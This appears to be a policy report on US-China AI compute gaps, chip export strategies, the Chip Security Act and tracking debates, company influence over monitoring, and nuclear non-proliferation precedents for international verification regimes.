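Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at just under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at most, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect all of China to reach only 1 to 2% of American output. The estimates probably differ partly because Epoch AI counts chips that Huawei builds with stockpiled foreign parts.

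The gap between models looks much smaller. *US vs China*, an unofficial online dashboard, puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percentage points, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023. It credits the figure to Stanford's 2026 index and to Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by which answers users prefer. Users may not notice differences that appear only on difficult work, so the leaderboard probably understates the American lead. The draft treaty's estimate of about six months suggests a clearer but still modest lead.

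A rough calculation shows how a sevenfold lead in chips could give only a short lead in time. Stanford HAI finds that the world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If better algorithms also make the same compute about three times as useful each year, as the draft treaty estimates, effective compute grows by 3.3 × 3 ≈ 9.9 times a year. Suppose that both countries grow at this rate, know the same methods and devote the same share of their chips to their largest training run. China, with about 1/7.2 of the compute, is then behind by

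ln(7.2) ÷ ln(9.9) ≈ 0.86 years, or about ten months

The same formula gives a rough estimate of what stricter controls could achieve. If China had to rely on Huawei and its total compute fell to a twenty-fifth of the American total, it would be about 17 months behind. At a hundredth, the lag would be two years. A government that cut off every foreign chip would therefore gain roughly 7 to 14 months. How much that matters depends on how quickly AI is advancing and what the leader does with the time.

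### Deny, sell or trade

In late 2024, the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, divided the debate over AI exports into strategies of control, diffusion and leverage. That debate was mostly about countries such as India and the Gulf states, but the same arguments apply to China.

The best case for denying chips is that China can't replace them soon. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that three million H200s in one year would give China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. Chinese companies could use them to close the gap in models and to build data centres that compete with American ones abroad. A lead also gives the leading country some time to test dangerous systems before a rival forces it to hurry. People who expect a sudden breakthrough find this argument strongest, because even a few months might then be decisive.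 The article weakens its case by overstating it. It says Huawei couldn't reach half of Nvidia's output by 2027 even if it made a hundred times as many chips, but on Epoch AI's figures a hundredfold increase would take Huawei to almost four times Nvidia's 2026 output.

Those who favour selling chips argue that refusing to sell gives away customers and creates competitors. The Carnegie Endowment cites commercial satellites, where American export controls may have helped foreign industries grow. Once a country has built its data centres and software around one supplier, switching is expensive, so whoever sells first may keep the market for years. Sales also keep the buyer dependent, which the seller's government can use later. Chinese chips are already good enough to compete in some areas. Epoch AI estimates that an Ascend 950DT provides less than a third as much arithmetic per dollar as Nvidia's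 B300, but about the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Memory bandwidth matters more when a model is generating answers than when it is being trained. The drawback of selling is that the buyer gets the computing power immediately, while the seller has to wait for the dependence to become useful and may never be willing to use it.

Under a strategy of leverage, the United States would trade access to chips for commitments. It could license H200 sales to Chinese companies that report their chips' locations, admit auditors or disclose large training runs. The companies would get chips that China can't make, and the United States would get information it can't get by refusing to sell. Supporters include people who want international safety standards. *A Costly Illusion of Control* adds to their case by arguing that no worldwide safety regime can exist without China and that export controls have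 prevented one. A buyer could stop cooperating after delivery, but the United States could limit the loss by approving only small deliveries or issuing licences that expire.

Trading is the only one of the three strategies aimed at getting China to accept monitoring, but it requires the most from the American government. Chinese officials have to believe that Washington will refuse chips if they reject the terms and deliver them if they accept. The events of November 2026 gave them little reason to believe either. The United States would also have less leverage if it demanded restraint instead of monitoring, because it can't safely stop alone, whereas it can act alone as a seller of chips.

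### Substitutes, smuggling and efficiency

Export controls give the target country a reason to build the chips it can't buy. Park's *The Great Decoupling* cites a projection by the research firm Bernstein that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market will fall from 39% in 2024 to 8% in 2026, while Huawei's reaches about half. Chinese experts quoted by the state-run Global Times expect American pressure on Nvidia to speed up this shift. The controls aren't the only cause. China was investing in its chip industry long before the 2022 restrictions and has put in more than $150 billion since 2014. But because of the controls, Chinese companies that would mostly have bought from Nvidia if they could choose freely now place orders with Huawei, and those orders pay for its next design.

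More orders don't remove Huawei's technical limits. Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind Nvidia in performance per chip until at least 2030. If Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its total output might stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. In that case, the gap in memory supply should shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but by then Nvidia will get about nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte as Huawei. Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits to make up for its coarser printing, but the first Ascend chip built this way is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia's first stacked chip.

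Smuggling has so far added more to China's computing power than progress at its own factories. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 is about a third of all the AI compute in the country. Some of this appears to have come through Malaysia, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports. Huawei also got around the controls by stockpiling more than 2.9 million processor dies from TSMC, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpiles by the end of 2026. It estimates that even smuggling in ten times as much memory as China makes would bring Huawei to only about 11% of Nvidia's output in 2028.

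Efficiency gains are harder to stop because they spread as ideas. Stanford HAI cites OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a model that matches xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with almost 90 times fewer parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). DeepSeek's models of late 2024 and early 2025 persuaded many people that Chinese companies could manage with fewer chips. An improvement that lets the follower do more with each chip usually helps the leader too, so the follower reaches any given level of ability sooner but doesn't necessarily end up fewer months behind. For a monitoring regime, how soon the follower reaches that level may matter more than the gap, since an ability that is dangerous today will eventually need so few chips that export controls can't keep it from anyone.

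Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that China's share of the world's AI compute will rise from about 11% to about 15% by 2031. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei unless China imports or smuggles many more chips, or other Chinese designers do much better. Epoch AI's estimate deserves more weight for the next two years because it models each source of memory separately, while the 15% is an assumption. There is little evidence either way for the years after 2030.

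### Should the leader settle early?

The United States would have good reason to write the rules now if its leverage were sure to shrink. But the evidence points to a slower decline than critics of the controls expect, and the American lead in chip production may even grow until 2028. This seems to favour waiting, though the United States would also lose something by doing so.

In the ten-point example, now counted per year, the leader could get 4 points without a deal and 6.5 with one. Suppose it waits three years and its controls work well, raising its own outside option to 5 points and lowering the follower's from 1 to 0.5. An even split of the remaining 4.5 points would give the leader 7.25 points a year, 0.75 more than if it had made the deal at the start. But it would have given up 2.5 points in each of the three years, and it would need ten years on the better terms to recover those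 7.5 points. If the follower's chip industry succeeded instead, raising the follower's outside option to 3 while the leader's stayed at 4, the leader would get 5.5 points a year and never recover what it gave up by waiting.

A leading state should therefore want to settle early even if it expects its lead in chips to grow, provided that racing without a deal is dangerous and the early terms will last. Either condition might not hold. An American government that thinks it is winning, and that the race isn't very dangerous, loses little by waiting. And if the agreement itself lets China buy chips, China will be stronger at the first review and may ask for better terms, as Powell's work on shifting power would predict.

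The disagreement over the figures may delay an agreement. Chinese negotiators who believe in Huawei's plans will expect better terms in 2030, while American negotiators who believe Epoch AI will expect China to be just as dependent then as it is now. Each side then has a reason to hold out, as in Fearon's standoffs. A shared count of how many chips each country makes and imports would help settle who is right, but the two governments would need at least a small monitoring agreement to produce one.

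## What can chip makers, cloud firms and AI developers win or block?

Governments issue export licences, but companies hold most of the information a monitoring regime would need. Chip makers know which chips they sold and to whom, cloud firms know who rents their machines, and AI developers keep the code and training logs. A government that wants to count chips or check a training run therefore has to bargain with its own companies as well as with other states.

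### Where company leverage comes from

Besides their records, companies own some of the tools that monitoring would need. In 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers track how their chips perform and can show where they are. It covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Those processors make up at most about 0.5% of the world's 20 million frontier AI chips, but the software gives Nvidia a working system to offer when officials ask for one.

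Companies also know more than officials about what is technically possible. The British think tank Chatham House finds that regulators mostly lack the computers and staff to test leading models themselves, so they depend on what developers choose to report. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, which Chatham House says is less than the major private labs spend in a week. If a company says that a check can't be built, such a regulator may be unable to verify the claim.

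Lobbying costs little compared with the sales at stake. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reports that Nvidia's lobbying spending rose from $90,000 in 2022 to nearly $5 million in 2025, and its lobbyists from 4 to 34. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in the three months to October 2026, so about five hours of those sales would cover its lobbying spending for 2025. Chatham House reports that the digital industry spent $175 million on lobbying in Brussels in 2025, over 50% more than four years earlier.

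A company can also threaten to build its next data centre in another country. A medium-sized country that wants the investment has to take this seriously. The threat is weaker against the United States, because an American company that moves abroad still needs American chips and usually a licence to export them.

### Sales, customers and secrets

Chip makers want to sell in every market, so they dislike monitoring features that make foreign buyers suspicious. But they would gain from those features if Washington allowed more exports because of them. How hard they fight probably depends on how many sales they still have to lose. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Nvidia has told its investors to expect no revenue from China, though it still makes some sales there. Its best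 chips are already shut out of China, so it loses less by accepting tracking now than it would have a few years ago.

Cloud firms sell confidentiality along with computing power. A bank or an AI developer puts its code and data on rented machines, and may leave if the provider shows inspectors what the customer is running. A cloud firm can therefore more easily let inspectors count its chips than see what they compute. It would also rather do the counting itself. A July 2025 draft of an American chip-tracking law, posted by the House Rules Committee, would have let companies headquartered in the United States, but not foreign ones, certify that all their chips abroad were accounted for, if they kept secure control of them.

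AI developers want to keep their methods secret, and they want any limit on training to bind their rivals too. Suppose a developer would lose 2 points from delayed products under a limit, and another 5 if an unrestrained rival overtook it. The lower risk of disaster is worth 3 points to the developer if everyone obeys the limit, but only 1 if it obeys alone. The developer would therefore lobby against a limit on itself alone, which would leave it 6 points worse off, but for a limit on everyone, which would leave it 1 point better off. An American developer's rivals include Chinese companies, so it has a reason to want either an international agreement or measures that hold those companies back.

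Chip makers, cloud firms and AI developers often have conflicting interests, so a government that wants a particular rule can usually find some companies to support it. Blocking chip sales to China, for example, helps American AI developers but costs Nvidia money.

### An assurance in Washington, a threat in Beijing

The dispute over location checks in exported chips is the clearest case of a company caught between two governments. The U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), as introduced in May of that year, would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require that every advanced chip have some location-verification mechanism before export. Exporters would have to report chips that turned up in the wrong place, reached the wrong user or showed signs of tampering. The department could keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. The bill also suggested that better protection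 against smuggling might allow larger shipments and looser export rules.

The bill ordered a study of further features, including ways to check what chips compute and ways to change how illegally acquired chips work, but it did not require an off-switch. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* describes an earlier plan by Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and one of the bill's sponsors, for rules that would both track chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up.

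On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain the "backdoor" risks of its H20, a chip designed to comply with American export limits. Washington had allowed H20 sales to resume only about two weeks earlier. The regulator cited American lawmakers' call for chip tracking, as well as unnamed American experts who supposedly said that Nvidia could already track its chips and disable them remotely (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*). It invoked laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025). Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

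It's hard to know how worried the Chinese officials were. Unnamed experts are weak evidence, and the summons suited a government that wants its companies to buy from Huawei. But the fear was reasonable. Washington wanted the feature as proof that chips had stayed where they should, yet a chip that reports its location to an American company can also reveal to the American government where China's data centres are. A sponsor of the bill was openly discussing chips that wouldn't start without permission, so Beijing had grounds to see the feature as a step towards disabling chips remotely.

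In August, Nvidia published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which argues that a built-in way to disable chips would help hackers. Its main precedent is the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip with a backdoor for the US government. Researchers soon found serious flaws in the chip. Nvidia said it preferred optional software that customers control. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* makes a similar argument against location checks, and warns that any weakness would also expose allied countries that depend on American chips.

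This objection is strong against off-switches, because anyone who stole the key could shut down equipment that hospitals and airports rely on. It is much weaker against a location check, in which the chip replies to a timed message and doesn't have to carry out commands. New code can contain mistakes, but software is easier to fix than hardware.

Lawmakers loosened the bill as they revised it. The July 2025 draft accepted on-site audits and company certifications as alternatives to electronic checks, and an August amendment extended the deadline from 180 days to a year (House Rules Committee, 2025). Signal-based checks would be the hardest of these methods to evade. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded in September 2026 that they would also be the cheapest. If so, companies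 that favour the other methods must have some reason besides saving money.

In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. The same month, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports Foster's claim that when he privately discussed the technical details with Nvidia's representatives, they reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia hasn't commented on his account.

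The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, points out that Nvidia had already called software for this purpose "technically feasible to develop". It also objects to the trade associations' demand that someone validate the technology at global scale before any law requires it. Few companies would install it at that scale without a law, so the demand could postpone the rule indefinitely. The associations had a fair point about testing, but a requirement that began with a few large buyers would have addressed it.

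Nvidia's later conduct makes Foster's account more believable. On 30 November 2026 it announced that some foreign cloud providers would have to run Fleet Intelligence, so that American auditors could confirm which chips the providers had and where. The politics had changed much more than the technology. Democrats had won control of Congress, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had stepped down for 11 days after reports about his relationship with an executive of Megaspeed. US authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore customer of Nvidia, over alleged chip smuggling to China, which the company denies.

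As of early December 2026, the Chip Security Act is close to becoming law. Eastland reports that congressional leaders have agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The current version of the act would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. By November, the Trump administration had discussed the act with lawmakers but had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

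The law would reveal where chips are but wouldn't let anyone disable them. Infobae reports that Foster plans to change that with a 2027 proposal requiring each advanced chip to verify a licence before it can operate. That would bring American law much closer to what the Chinese regulator alleged in 2025. China might one day accept the timed message if a joint office ran the servers and Chinese engineers could examine the code. But it has little reason to accept reports that go to the US Commerce Department, especially if the next law adds the licence check.

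### Evaluators inside the labs

Chip makers have been arguing about where hardware is located, while some AI developers have offered to let outsiders observe training. The idea of slowing AI development was already public in July 2026, in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", but the letter gave outsiders no access to labs and left every company free to continue as before.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a more specific proposal in September. As Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst, described it to The Indian Express, an independent evaluator would work inside the company with an employee's access and could test a model during training. Certain checkpoints would take effect once the model showed specified dangerous abilities. The evaluator could detect changes that counting chips would miss, such as a small, late training step that made a model much more capable.

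Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). The matching promises partly solve the problem of one company being bound while its competitor is not. But no American law requires the companies to give evaluators access, so either could narrow or end it. An evaluator would have the most to report when a valuable model was nearly ready, which is also when the company would lose the most by stopping.

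The proposal gives other governments nothing directly. An evaluator working inside an American company with its permission would reassure China only if Beijing received the findings and believed them. Whole-lab inspection differs mainly in that each country's own inspectors would work in the other's labs. Still, embedded evaluators would have to settle some of the same practical questions as foreign inspectors, such as which records to read and how to keep what they learn secret.

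Amodei's essay also calls for measures to preserve the American lead, including blocking chip sales to China and limiting distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Zhao expects Beijing to judge the competitive effects of such a package along with its safety benefits. When a reporter asked about the essay on 14 September, China's Foreign Ministry criticised "threat narratives" and confrontation. The ministry was responding to Amodei's warnings about a Chinese lead and took no position on evaluators.

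China already has legal powers that the American proposal lacks. Its regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, and can require a safety assessment before launch. However, these powers depend on whether a company offers an AI service to the public in mainland China, so a powerful model kept for internal use might escape most of them. Newer Chinese guidance recommends that developers validate safety during training and lists deceptive and self-improving models as risks, but it isn't binding. In a negotiation, China could offer the legal force of its inspections, and the United States could offer continuous access during training.

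On 29 September, six American technology companies signed a White House accord with President Trump. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), describes a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Such an auditor can check whether a company follows its own procedures, which is useful if the procedures are good, but the companies keep control of them. The audit also would not necessarily show another government how much compute a company had used.

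### What governments can compel

American officials may have to rely on offers like these because their power to force disclosure is uncertain. In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) expect companies to resist on grounds of privacy and trade secrecy. They cite a 2016 case in which Apple went to court to challenge an FBI demand that it help open the iPhone of a suspected terrorist in San Bernardino. The FBI paid someone else to break into the phone before the court heard the dispute, so no judge settled whether the government could compel a company to help in this way.

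Bernabei and colleagues suggest that firmware on AI chips should collect only a little information, such as snapshots of a model's weights or whether its training has crossed a compute threshold. The weights are the numbers that make up the finished model, so anyone who obtained a full copy would have the model. Companies would have a weaker case for refusing a yes-or-no report on the threshold, because it reveals far less.

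Export licences avoid part of the legal problem, because a government can require information as a condition of selling abroad, but they cover only exported chips. The scheme would leave out the 72% of recent AI compute that stays in the United States, while an American department kept a list of the chips sold abroad. That suits American developers and cloud firms. A foreign government would be right to call it surveillance of its own companies, and would presumably ask for equal coverage before accepting it as the basis of a treaty.

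### Help with the rules, or control of them?

Companies have sometimes asked for stricter rules than governments wanted. Altman told a US Senate hearing that the United States should lead in creating an international agency to verify how developers use compute. Under President Biden, leading labs also voluntarily committed to report vulnerabilities and describe what their models could do. Bernabei and colleagues take this as a sign that developers might accept monitoring firmware more readily than privacy critics expect. Nvidia now says it supports a law that would give the Commerce Department explicit authority over remote access to chips and so remove the legal doubt over the November rule. Engineers at these companies are also the people most likely to know which checks would fail in a working data centre.

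The lobbying record, however, suggests that chip and equipment makers can block or weaken rules. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, led a campaign to remove the Gain AI Act from the defence bill. The act would have given American companies first claim on AI chips, ahead of buyers in China. Three people told CBS News that Nvidia's general counsel was in regular contact with senior Commerce officials, and two said he sometimes called them several times a day. A former official said people in the department saw its priority shift from national security to Nvidia's success. Most of these sources are anonymous, and Nvidia describes the counsel's conduct as "respectful back-and-forth". Equipment makers had a smaller success in 2026, when lawmakers softened the Match Act, a companion to the Chip Security Act that restricts chipmaking tools. It now requires firms like ASML to get American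 permission to service restricted machines in China, rather than banning them from doing so.

Checks run by companies have also had problems. Nvidia already asks buyers of its most powerful servers to certify their use and accept inspections, but GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* reports that local salespeople, who have a reason to keep selling, often do the inspecting. Prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has published no penalties for breaking its new requirements for foreign cloud providers. An auditor who answered to a government or an international agency would cost more but would have no financial stake in sales.

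The evidence suggests that chip makers try to shape rules to suit themselves, though they don't always succeed. Nvidia couldn't stop the Chip Security Act once its political support weakened. Eight months before Nvidia began to require tracking, its trade association had said tracking might be infeasible, so governments should pay for independent tests before they accept such a claim. The developers' offers are harder to judge. Amodei's proposal would expose Anthropic to more scrutiny than the law requires, but it would also hold back Chinese competitors, so either a sincere safety advocate or a self-interested company could have written it. It would be stronger evidence of a developer's motives if an evaluator published something damaging and kept its access afterwards.

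Nvidia may still benefit from the tracking requirement it resisted. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* suggests that the requirement could ease some lawmakers' concerns. If the Act passes, Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software will be available when the Commerce Department looks for an acceptable tracking method. If the department accepted it, foreign cloud providers would build their records around it, and Nvidia would have a reason to oppose any neutral replacement.

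## Have other states accepted monitoring rules written by the strongest before?

Since 1945 the strongest states have several times written rules for monitoring a dangerous technology, and most other states have eventually accepted them. Many took decades, and they usually got something in return, such as money, access to the technology or a change in the inspections. The earliest attempt failed in 1946, when the Soviet Union rejected an American plan to put atomic energy under international control.

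### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States, presented the Baruch Plan to a United Nations commission of 12 countries. Only the United States had atomic bombs then. The text in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) proposed a new international authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant that could make bomb material in dangerous quantities, and license and inspect other atomic work. No country would have been able to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. Baruch wanted quick penalties because he thought a state that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months.

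The plan exempted nobody in the long run, but the United States would have kept its advantage until late in the process. The United States would have stopped making bombs and disposed of its existing ones only once the controls were working, while the authority would have surveyed the world's uranium early on. If the plan had broken down halfway, the Soviet Union would have revealed its mines, and perhaps its secret bomb programme, to a rival that still had its bombs. Coe and Vaynman describe this danger of inspections that expose too much.

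Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, so each government was asking the other to take the first risk. According to a US chronology posted by ICAAD, a human-rights organisation, his plan would have banned atomic weapons first and required all stocks to be destroyed within three months of ratification. The Soviet Union would have kept its veto.

America's partners had doubts too. Time's *International* reported that delegates privately called the ban on vetoes "unrealistic", and Time's *Atomic Age* described Britain, Canada and the Netherlands as unhappy with American inflexibility. They still voted for the plan, which the commission approved on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The General Assembly backed it by 40 votes to 6 in 1948,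 but the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council. A parliamentary paper from the National Library of New Zealand records Soviet diplomats' complaint that the authority would be a trust dominated by the United States through its reliable majority, and the two votes suggest that this complaint had some merit.

Better terms might not have helped. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's files, notes that Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. In November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, after a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose any verification. But forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Gromyko was only one diplomat speaking in hindsight, but the timing supports him. The Soviet Union tested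 its first bomb in August 1949, less than three years after the commission's vote, so the United States would have had to offer Stalin something worth more to him than a weapon he expected to have soon.

### A treaty with five exemptions

By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from everyone else. Roland Timerbaev, a Soviet negotiator, recalls in a memoir published in translation by the International Panel on Fissile Materials that Soviet officials believed roughly ten more countries could soon build them. They worried most about West Germany. The two countries jointly chaired the 18-nation disarmament committee in Geneva, and they agreed on texts with each other before presenting them to the other members. In the autumn of 1966 they did much of the drafting in the chief American negotiator's hotel room in New York.

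The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and took effect in March 1970. It lets the five countries that had tested a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons, and it doesn't require them to admit inspectors. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

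Other governments saw the inequality at once. *Intelligence Memorandum* (2023), an archive's summary of a US document from the negotiations, lists West Germany, Italy, Japan and India among the countries that objected. They worried about discrimination, their security and their scientific progress. According to the National Security Archive's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments*, American officials recognised that countries without the bomb feared "second class status" and wanted the treaty to put some duties on the nuclear powers. Amendments from Mexico led to Article VI, in which every member promises to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and disarming.

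Countries without nuclear weapons also won a right to peaceful nuclear technology. Willy Brandt, West Germany's foreign minister, insisted on it. George Bunn, one of the American negotiators, recalls in *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article* (2006) that telling the Germans they couldn't enrich uranium was "out of the question" if they were to join. In December 1967 President Johnson also offered to open American civilian plants to IAEA inspection. The United States conceded little, since its military sites stayed closed, but the offer addressed a complaint from German and Japanese industry that only their companies would be inspected.

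### How Euratom changed the inspections

The hardest dispute was over who would inspect Western Europe. Euratom, the nuclear agency of the six Common Market countries, already had its own inspectors. West Germany and Italy didn't want the IAEA's inspectors as well, because some might be Soviet citizens. The Soviet Union refused to rely on inspections run by West Germany and its allies. It also refused to open its own civilian plants, and so accepted that France, as a nuclear power, would be exempt. At one stage the American draft left out the inspection article.

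An American official suggested treating Euratom's inspectors like a company's bookkeepers and the IAEA's like outside accountants who check the books. The European governments couldn't agree on this, and the negotiators in Geneva had no authority to go further. Bunn and Timerbaev worked on a compromise anyway. Their text let countries accept IAEA inspections "either individually or together with other States", so Euratom's members could negotiate as a group without the text naming Euratom. The American and Soviet delegations each told their own capital that the other side had drafted it.

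The disguise seems to have lasted until at least October 1967, when an American ambassador recommended what was probably the same text to Euratom, calling it the Soviet draft (Schaetzel 1967, *Aide-Memoire to Commissioner Martino by Robert Schaetzel*). He thought the text would let the European countries negotiate collectively.

The members of Euratom, apart from France, signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but did not ratify it until they had agreed detailed inspection standards with the IAEA. Bunn says this gave them enough leverage to protect Euratom's position. They ratified in May 1975, almost seven years after the treaty opened for signature. The superpowers needed West Germany to join because a large part of the treaty's purpose was to keep it from getting nuclear weapons. West Germany therefore helped decide how the inspections would work, even though it was the country the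 superpowers most wanted to inspect.

### Who joined, who refused and who left

About 190 states now belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. France and China joined only in 1992, even though it exempted them. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons. India objected from the start that the treaty let five countries keep nuclear weapons while requiring others to forgo them.

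North Korea is the clearest example of a state leaving a monitoring system. It left the IAEA in June 1994, according to Wikipedia's *Member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency*. North Korea claimed that it no longer had to admit inspectors, but the IAEA held that its inspection agreement was still binding, according to a document on Policy Commons. Later that year the United States promised North Korea two power reactors and fuel oil in return for freezing its nuclear programme. The deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next year and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

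The nuclear powers have kept their promise to share peaceful nuclear technology better than their promise to disarm. According to a working paper published by the United Nations, 146 IAEA members have taken part in technical cooperation, including 35 of the least developed countries. But Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that nine countries still had 12,241 nuclear warheads in January 2025, 90% of them American or Russian. The last treaty limiting those two arsenals expired in February 2026.

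Countries without nuclear weapons had their best chance to demand more in 1995, when the treaty's first 25 years ran out. They agreed to extend it indefinitely in return for new promises, including a ban on nuclear tests and work towards a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The test ban has not taken effect, and the Middle East zone has not been created. Since then, dissatisfied members have mostly had to protest at the conferences that review the treaty every few years. The conference of May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) cites disagreement over disarmament as the reason, while Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a deadlock over Iran.

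Almost no member has left over the failure to disarm. The treaty gives many of them assurance that their neighbours won't build a bomb, and they would lose that by leaving. A regime can evidently last for decades even when some members think its founders broke their word.

### Stricter inspections, for those who agree

After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme while a member of the IAEA in good standing. Existing agreements concentrated on material that governments had declared, so in 1997 the IAEA approved the Additional Protocol. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021), it gives inspectors wider access to information and sites so that they can also look for undeclared activities.

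Each country has to accept the protocol separately. Australia did so within months, but the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024) lists Algeria as having signed in 2018 without bringing it into force. By the end of 2024, 27 years after the protocol was introduced, 137 of the 188 states without nuclear weapons had both it and a standard inspection agreement in force, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Another 47 had only the standard agreement and four had neither, so about a quarter had still not accepted the protocol's stricter checks.

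Brazil objects on principle to making the IAEA's Additional Protocol, a voluntary measure, the standard for everyone, and Iran suspended the protocol in 2021. Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* adds that accepting the protocol doesn't quickly settle doubts. At the end of 2022, the IAEA could conclude that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 74 of the 134 countries with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, because it was still evaluating the other 60.

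The strongest states had more trouble tightening nuclear inspections than introducing them. In 1968 they could offer technology and disarmament in exchange for the first inspections. By 1997 many countries thought they had already done their part of that bargain and saw no reason to accept stricter inspections.

### A club of nuclear suppliers

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan began meeting in London the next year to agree on conditions for nuclear exports. They published their guidelines in 1978. The group, known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, has no treaty, and each member applies the guidelines through its own export laws.

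Buyers had no vote when the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted its most demanding rule in 1992. Under that rule, a country without recognised nuclear weapons could buy reactors or fuel only if it let the IAEA inspect all its nuclear activities. Even a state that refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty had to accept the treaty's inspections if it wanted to buy a reactor. The suppliers' ability to impose this condition is an example of Gruber's go-it-alone power. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, point out that export clubs are easier to start than other international regimes because the countries they affect often don't have to consent.

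The Nuclear Suppliers Group has grown from 7 members to 48. Argentina, South Africa and Brazil had each kept parts of their nuclear programmes outside full inspection, but accepted it before joining in the mid-1990s. China joined in 2004. It still built more reactors in Pakistan, which doesn't meet the group's conditions, and argued that it had promised them before joining.

India held out for more than three decades. The restrictions slowed its nuclear power programme, but it developed its own reactors and kept its weapons. In 2008, after heavy lobbying by the United States, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India. In return, India agreed to open 14 of its 22 power reactors to inspectors. Exclusion therefore eventually led to some monitoring, but on terms much closer to India's than to the group's. Since 2016, China has been among the members blocking India from joining.

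Emery-Xu and colleagues see a general weakness in arrangements that exclude some countries. Those countries will protest unless they get compensation, and companies in the member states want to sell to them. The pressure to relax the rules increases as the danger seems to fade. After the Cold War, for example, a much looser arrangement replaced the strict Western controls on exports to communist countries.

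### Chemical weapons and equal duties

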